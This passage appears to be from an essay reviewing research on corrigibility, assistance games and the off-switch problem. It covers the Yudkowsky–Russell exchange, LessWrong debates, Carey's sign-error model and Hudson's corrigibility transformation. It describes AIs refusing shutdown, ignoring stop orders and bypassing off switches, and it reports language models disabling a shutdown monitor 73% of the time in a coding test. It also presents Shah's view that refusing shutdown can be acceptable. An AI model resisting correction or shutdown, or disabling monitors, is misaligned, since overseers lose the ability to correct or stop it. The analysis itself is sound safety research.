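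An AI can also be impossible to correct, at least for a while, even when its prior doesn't rule out the truth. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block has to go at the side for the shape the person wants, but could go at the side or on top for the other shape, an L. The robot assumes that she places blocks as if she were working alone. If it first gives her shape probability b, then seeing her put a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 30% rises only to 46%, so the robot still thinks she more likely wants the L and finishes it. It also finishes the L if she puts her block on top. She therefore can't stop the robot from building the L whenever it starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants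 it.

The game ends before the robot can see more evidence, so the example doesn't show that it would stay wrong forever. As a fix, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the human chooses her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would then put the block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the other shape.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a more lasting failure. In a repeated version of the off-switch game, he and Smitha Milli hid from the AI some of the features that determine what people want. When enough of them were missing, the AI could become confidently wrong and even disobey in the first round. Adding irrelevant features did no lasting damage, because the AI eventually ruled them out.

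Alexander had written that Yudkowsky's argument applies even if the AI's goal is only 0.1% different from the human one. Russell replied that such an AI could still serve people well. If its prior rules out the true utility function but allows one so close that maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than they would be by themselves.

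This is true if 0.1% measures how much people lose, but a small error in the goal can cause a much larger loss. For example, people might care equally about a thousand things, and the AI's goal might leave out one of them, which the AI then reduces to nothing. People lose 0.1% if the value of an outcome is the sum of the thousand, but they lose everything if it is the product, because an outcome missing any one of them is then worthless.

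Yudkowsky replied that with any learning rule that anyone can now state, the AI will stop looking for evidence while its average goal is still far from human values, and that maximising this average would destroy all human value. He gave no proof. He said that if someone stated a rule in English, either it would be too vague to mean anything or he could show how it would kill people. He granted that a textbook from the future might contain a simple rule that works. He said an AI built with that rule would be a good sovereign, but if the designers left out one line of the code, the AI wouldn't let them put it back.

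Alexander didn't feel qualified to judge between them. He thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of the human utility function that nobody could correct. Everything Yudkowsky wrote made sense to him if it could, and everything Russell wrote made sense to him if it couldn't.

### What other CHAI researchers think

Lawrence Chan, then a doctoral student at CHAI with Russell as one of his advisers, sided mostly with Yudkowsky. He agreed with Russell that people want a shutdown button so that the human and the AI together achieve good outcomes, and he thought uncertainty about values explains why the button is useful. But he didn't think designers should build an AI that uses this reasoning to decide whether to obey the button. If they get the prior or the model of human behaviour wrong, the AI soon stops obeying the button, just when people most need to switch it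 off. He wanted methods that still work when designers get the AI "a fair bit wrong".

Chan also warned against assuming that CHAI researchers all shared the same views. By his estimate, fewer than half of them focused on the risks of very advanced AI, and about a quarter of those worked on assistance games. He reported that in another student's informal survey at CHAI, two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. He didn't say how many people answered or what the question was, so the result shows only that Russell's view had critics within his own center. Chan also thought that the two men were partly talking past each other and that Russell's actual views were more nuanced than the excerpts suggested.

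Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who did his PhD at CHAI, calls assistance games "math poetry" about what people want from AI. He means that they describe a good AI without explaining how to build one. Hadfield-Menell similarly told Filan that they are primarily an analytical tool. He didn't think that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would, by itself, do much to reduce existential risk.

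Shah isn't troubled by an AI that refuses to be switched off, provided its designers have specified everything correctly. If an angry toddler wishes its parents were dead, the parents don't serve the child by killing themselves. He also thinks it's fine for such an AI to end up with a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because they expect designers to get them wrong, but this AI would spend a very long time getting its goal right.

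He supports this with a rough calculation. A superintelligent AI might have billions of years to improve the universe. A thousand-year delay is one millionth of a billion years, so if value builds up evenly, the delay reduces the total by a millionth. Waiting that long to learn a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, is worthwhile if the answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the total.

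The calculation assumes that the AI cares about the distant future as much as the present. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, a thousand-year delay would eliminate more than 99.99% of the total value. The calculation also covers only questions that the AI considers open. An AI that gives V zero probability has no reason to find out whether V is correct. Even a very patient AI could spend the thousand years studying people without letting them switch it off.

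Shah granted that the safety margin may be narrow, since a slightly wrong model of how behaviour reflects values might lead to a goal that is catastrophic to maximise. He wasn't sure this would happen, because people provide so much evidence that they don't want to be murdered. One commenter was more worried about an AI that learns only from what people do. Hardly anyone spends the day writing a program to bring about utopia, so such an AI might badly misjudge how much people would like a utopia. Shah replied that a realistic AI would also learn from what people say.

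He doesn't work on assistance games, mainly because he expects advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning. Training shapes how a network behaves on its training examples, but many different programs would behave the same way on those examples. Only some of them would stay uncertain about what people want, and he says nobody knows how to make sure training produces one of those.

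## Whether the fault lies in the AI's starting beliefs: the debate on LessWrong

Russell called it absurd to give an AI a prior that rules out what people actually want. Four months earlier, in June 2022, Ivan Vendrov had based a full argument on the same point on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI safety. Almost none of the alignment researchers Vendrov knew thought uncertainty about the goal was a promising approach, and they most often gave fully updated deference as the reason. He thought this was a poor reason, though he didn't claim the approach would work.

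In Vendrov's reading of Yudkowsky's three-function example, the AI assigns zero probability to V, what people really value. He thinks any supporter of Russell's approach would agree that V needs a nonzero probability. A prior that provides this is easy to describe in the abstract. For example, the Solomonoff prior covers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight, so it includes every utility function that a program can compute. Reasoning with such a prior might be hopelessly slow, but Vendrov treats that as a separate problem. He therefore assumes that V is one of the three candidates and asks whether the objection still holds.

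The AI still refuses to shut down, because it expects to do better than people whichever candidate is correct. Vendrov argues that if the AI is right about this, people would lose something they value by shutting it down. If not, the AI holds a mistaken belief, and he expects more capable AIs to make fewer mistakes. The earlier illustration supports him, since people gained from the AI's disobedience when V was on the list.

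A very capable AI could still be mistaken because of a bug, but Vendrov notes that bugs threaten almost every approach to alignment. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will select AIs more for getting things done than for having true beliefs. Keeping an AI's beliefs accurate may then make it perform worse, and a developer who accepts this may lose to one who doesn't. Vendrov concludes that the problem of fully updated deference is really two other problems, misspecified priors and the loss of performance from keeping beliefs accurate.

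### What counts as a mistake

One commenter replied that an AI's meta-utility function partly determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose one AI takes people's values to be whatever their choices reveal, and another takes them to be whatever people would endorse after long reflection. A woman has smoked for thirty years and resolves every January to quit. The two AIs can agree on every fact about her, including when she will next smoke, and still disagree about whether to give her a cigarette. Greater intelligence wouldn't resolve the disagreement. If the designers chose the wrong meta-utility function, the AI's refusal to shut down is a mistake according to V but not by the AI's own standard.

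Another commenter doubted that the Solomonoff prior was a clear proposal. A program that scores outcomes doesn't predict what anyone will do, so it isn't obvious how a camera image should make one program more likely than another. The AI also needs an assumption about how people's values affect their behavior. Thirty years of smoking can fit both "she wants to smoke" and "she wants to quit but keeps failing." Giving V some probability therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI will identify it.

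Someone also asked why designers would put such a prior into a superintelligent AI when they could update it first and inspect the values it had learned. Vendrov agreed that they should do as much of this as possible, but he expected some uncertainty to remain and wanted the deployed AI to keep it.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, thought Vendrov had set aside the problem that made people want corrigibility. Uncertainty doesn't make an AI corrigible once the AI has taken in all the evidence, so designers still need a procedure for learning values that gives the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers expect that to be very hard and are mostly resigned to a wrong prior, or to evidence that can't settle what people value. Corrigibility appealed to them as an "out", a way for people to survive getting the values wrong.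 Christiano reads fully updated deference as an argument that uncertainty can't provide that.

This counters Vendrov's conclusion but not his diagnosis. The fault does lie in the prior, or in the rule that connects behaviour to values, but people want an off switch because they expect faults there. Vendrov replied that perhaps they disagreed only about teaching. He would rather send enthusiasts to direct critiques of value learning's premises, because "corrigibility" doesn't fit neatly into assistance games and had confused him.

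Christiano was optimistic if it would be a long time before an AI had learned everything. After a discussion with Russell, he understood Russell to accept that inferring human goals may be hard even with unlimited data. Russell hoped that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that people would always have a model of human values good enough for the AIs of the day. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI automated much of the cognitive science. Vendrov liked the idea of gaining time, and thought it might be decisive if AI also took over alignment research.

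Christiano was less worried than many about an AI misunderstanding what people want. He thought an AI with realistic uncertainty about human preferences would have little doubt that people don't want to be murdered, so he didn't expect an AI to kill people out of ignorance.

He also doubted that fully updated deference would matter much if "narrow" value learning works. In this approach, an AI learns people's more limited, immediate preferences instead of a complete account of what is good. These might include wanting to stay informed and be able to stop the AI. The AI would then be corrigible because it has learned what people want, and learning more need not make it less corrigible. An AI that is certain people want a working off switch has at least as much reason to preserve it as one that is still finding out. Christiano thought narrow value learning might work well enough that nobody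 would need a clever theory of corrigibility, but even then he wasn't convinced that uncertainty about rewards would be solving the main problems.

### An AI with a sign error

In 2017, Carey worked out how a fault in the reward function affects an assistance game. In his scenario, the AI can take a safe action or a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a fact about the human's preferences, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ. There is a 90% chance that the programmers wrote the reward function correctly and a 10% chance that they made a sign error.

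| Choice | Score if θ = 0 | Score if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true score | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty AI scores it | 2 | 54 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

The faulty AI has the right probabilities for θ but doesn't know that its reward function may be wrong. That function always scores the risky action highest, so the AI takes it whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower her average by 2.5, and the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so she would do better not to use the AI at all.

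Adding a shutdown button after the AI has started on the risky path changes nothing. The AI expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. It also learns nothing about θ from the human's order to stop. Carey's AI assumes that the human picks the best option more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Because it thinks carrying on is best for either value of θ, it can only interpret the order as a mistake that is equally likely in both cases. The theorem behind the off-switch game doesn't apply, because that theorem requires the AI's beliefs to be correct given the evidence.

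Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the AI to stop when told. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if some route to the risky outcome bypasses the shutdown button, the faulty AI takes it, and her average is negative again.

Carey tried rewarding the AI for shutting down, and met the difficulties that Soares and colleagues had described. Even if the reward exactly matches what the AI would get by continuing, this approach fails when avoiding the button brings a small gain, for example because the AI can use the button's parts for something else.

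Carey concluded that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on a flawless prior and reward function. He proposed a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, with code that programmers could check rigorously. Even if its goal or prior were wrong, the rest of the AI would need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game, but he didn't construct one. The module reduces the amount of code that has to be perfect, but designers would still have to give a faulty AI a reason to leave it alone, which is the original problem of corrigibility.

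### Goals that behaviour can't tell apart

An AI can also fail to learn V when V has a fair share of the prior and the reward function contains no error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved a general version of the limit in their block-building game. Suppose the human's goal has k best moves, a rival goal has m, and she makes a move that is best for both. A robot that treats her as working alone raises its probability for her goal from b to at most

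m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

In the block game, k is 1 and m is 2, so the move doubles the odds of her goal, and it can't do more however rational she is. If the robot initially gave her goal a 1% probability, it would take seven such moves to raise that above 50%. If the two goals have exactly the same best moves, the odds never change, and the robot keeps favouring whichever goal its prior favoured. This weakens the case for deference, because Vendrov's condition holds and yet watching people never leads the robot to V.

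Their remedy, a robot that assumes she picks her moves to inform it, helps her more. She can steer such a robot to her goal as long as it starts by giving that goal a probability above zero. This guarantee requires every goal to have its own signal and signalling to carry no penalty for her. It gives her control over which goal the robot adopts, but it doesn't keep the robot open to later signals. If the human is perfectly rational, one move makes the robot certain. The robot is then fully updated, because no later signal can lower a probability of 1.

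Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out moves that make no sense under any of the goals. They remark that a robot seeing such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. In December 2025, people on LessWrong disputed whether a capable AI would react that way to human protests.

### Thirty bits of surprise

The dispute began in the comments on a post by Gillen (2025), *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. The "basin of attraction" is Christiano's idea that an AI close enough to corrigible will help its makers fix its remaining flaws. Gillen expects engineers to fix every flaw their tests reveal and then run out of evidence. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm ten years later. The storm represents the AI's situation after it has run large research projects, improved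 itself and thought hard about its own reasons for acting.

He describes the original aim of corrigibility as an AI that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", and says designers must make sure this understanding survives everything the AI later learns. In one of his examples of how it might not survive, a person consults an imagined mentor only when the mentor seems to know more, so the mentor becomes irrelevant once the person has learned enough. Gillen thinks it is easy to construct a toy prior under which certain beliefs are never revised, but that building this into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

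One commenter had argued for a wide basin in an earlier post, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*. On that view, a nearly aligned AI would realise that fallible people built its goal and would want any mismatch corrected. The change would look bad by the AI's current goal, but the AI can't rely on a goal that may be wrong to decide whether that goal should be changed. It would still need some other standard. A desire to be what its makers intended would provide one, but then the AI would accept correction because of that desire rather than its uncertainty. The post also cites reassuring answers from GPT-4, but these show only that the model could state the argument, which doesn't establish that it would act on it.

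Under Gillen's post, the commenter described an AI that does something a person dislikes, is told never to do it again, and revises its view of what people want. The commenter asked why this wasn't corrigibility. Gillen answered that the behaviour is corrigible but the mechanism isn't, because it stops working after enough updates, whereas corrigibility is supposed to last even if the designers got the goal wrong. When Gillen then pointed to fully updated deference, the commenter replied that it asks for the impossible, because a rational agent can't let people change their minds forever without ever concluding that they are confused or lying. In the commenter's view, the agent will eventually work out human values at least as well as people could by correcting it, and will then treat people only as a source of data. The commenter was content to call whatever deference remains "corrigibility".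 Both accept that uncertainty alone won't produce unlimited deference, but they disagree about whether people will need it.

The commenter thinks they won't, because a good reasoner never becomes impossible to persuade. If people give it about 30 bits of evidence against its view, such as an event it had given odds of about one in a billion, it should suspect that its list of hypotheses is missing the truth and look for new ones. People who were plainly frightened and trying to switch it off could provide that evidence. This is a good objection to any argument that depends on a permanently fixed list of utility functions, since a capable AI could presumably add to its list.

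The commenter also claimed, wrongly, that the next update is as likely to lower an AI's confidence as to raise it. The expected change is zero, but an AI that is 99% sure of something may expect a 99% chance of a small rise in confidence and a 1% chance of a large drop.

Whether protests add up to 30 bits depends on how the AI explains them. Carey's faulty AI gives each shutdown order a probability below 1%, or more than 6.6 bits of surprise. If it treats the orders as independent slips, five in a row exceed 30 bits. Standard updating would still leave its beliefs about θ unchanged, because both values of θ gave the orders the same low probability. But an AI that also monitored how badly all its hypotheses were predicting might start looking for a new one.

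Now suppose the AI starts with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that its operators have a lasting misconception about its plans, which would make them protest every time. However many times they protest, the protests then carry at most about 10 bits of surprise in total, because that hypothesis predicts them all. To reach 30 bits, the AI would have to start by giving the hypothesis a probability of less than one in a billion, and people are wrong far more often than that. The commenter required that the people look genuinely afraid and not confused, but the AI would judge this using the same model of people that may be wrong.

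An AI may also see nothing surprising. Carey considers a safeguard in which the AI follows human orders for a trial period and defers permanently if it predicted them badly. This fails if the AI's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the AI always performs the bad one when acting for itself. During the trial, people repeatedly choose the good action and the AI scores its predictions as perfect, so it then does the bad one indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the AI ignores shutdown orders forever.

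Even an AI that looks for new hypotheses needs a way to choose among them. Physicists could test relativity against Newton's theory by measurement, but an AI comparing two accounts of what people value has to rely on its rule for connecting behaviour to values. If that rule is wrong, considering more hypotheses may not help.

### A design that doesn't rely on uncertainty

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Hudson (2026) starts from almost any goal and changes how the AI earns its reward. The AI can freely refuse updates, including shutdown. Before each action, it predicts how well that action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates. Its reward is that prediction, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting, and it cares only about this immediate reward. Sabotaging the off switch would waste effort, because the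 prediction is already made as if the AI could refuse freely, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. The AI therefore has a reason to accept correction even if it is certain of a wrong goal. Hudson's proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, that updates arrive through designated channels, and that disrupting those channels would reduce the AI's reward at least slightly. Hudson also shows that the change doesn't reduce performance, provided the world responds to the AI's actions in the same way whichever goal it has. In a coding test, three language models worked under a monitor that could shut them down. They disabled it 73% of the time when told simply to pass the tests, and 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed goal. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show that training would instil the goal reliably.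 Hudson also warns that an AI that accepts every update could still do serious damage before anyone sends one.
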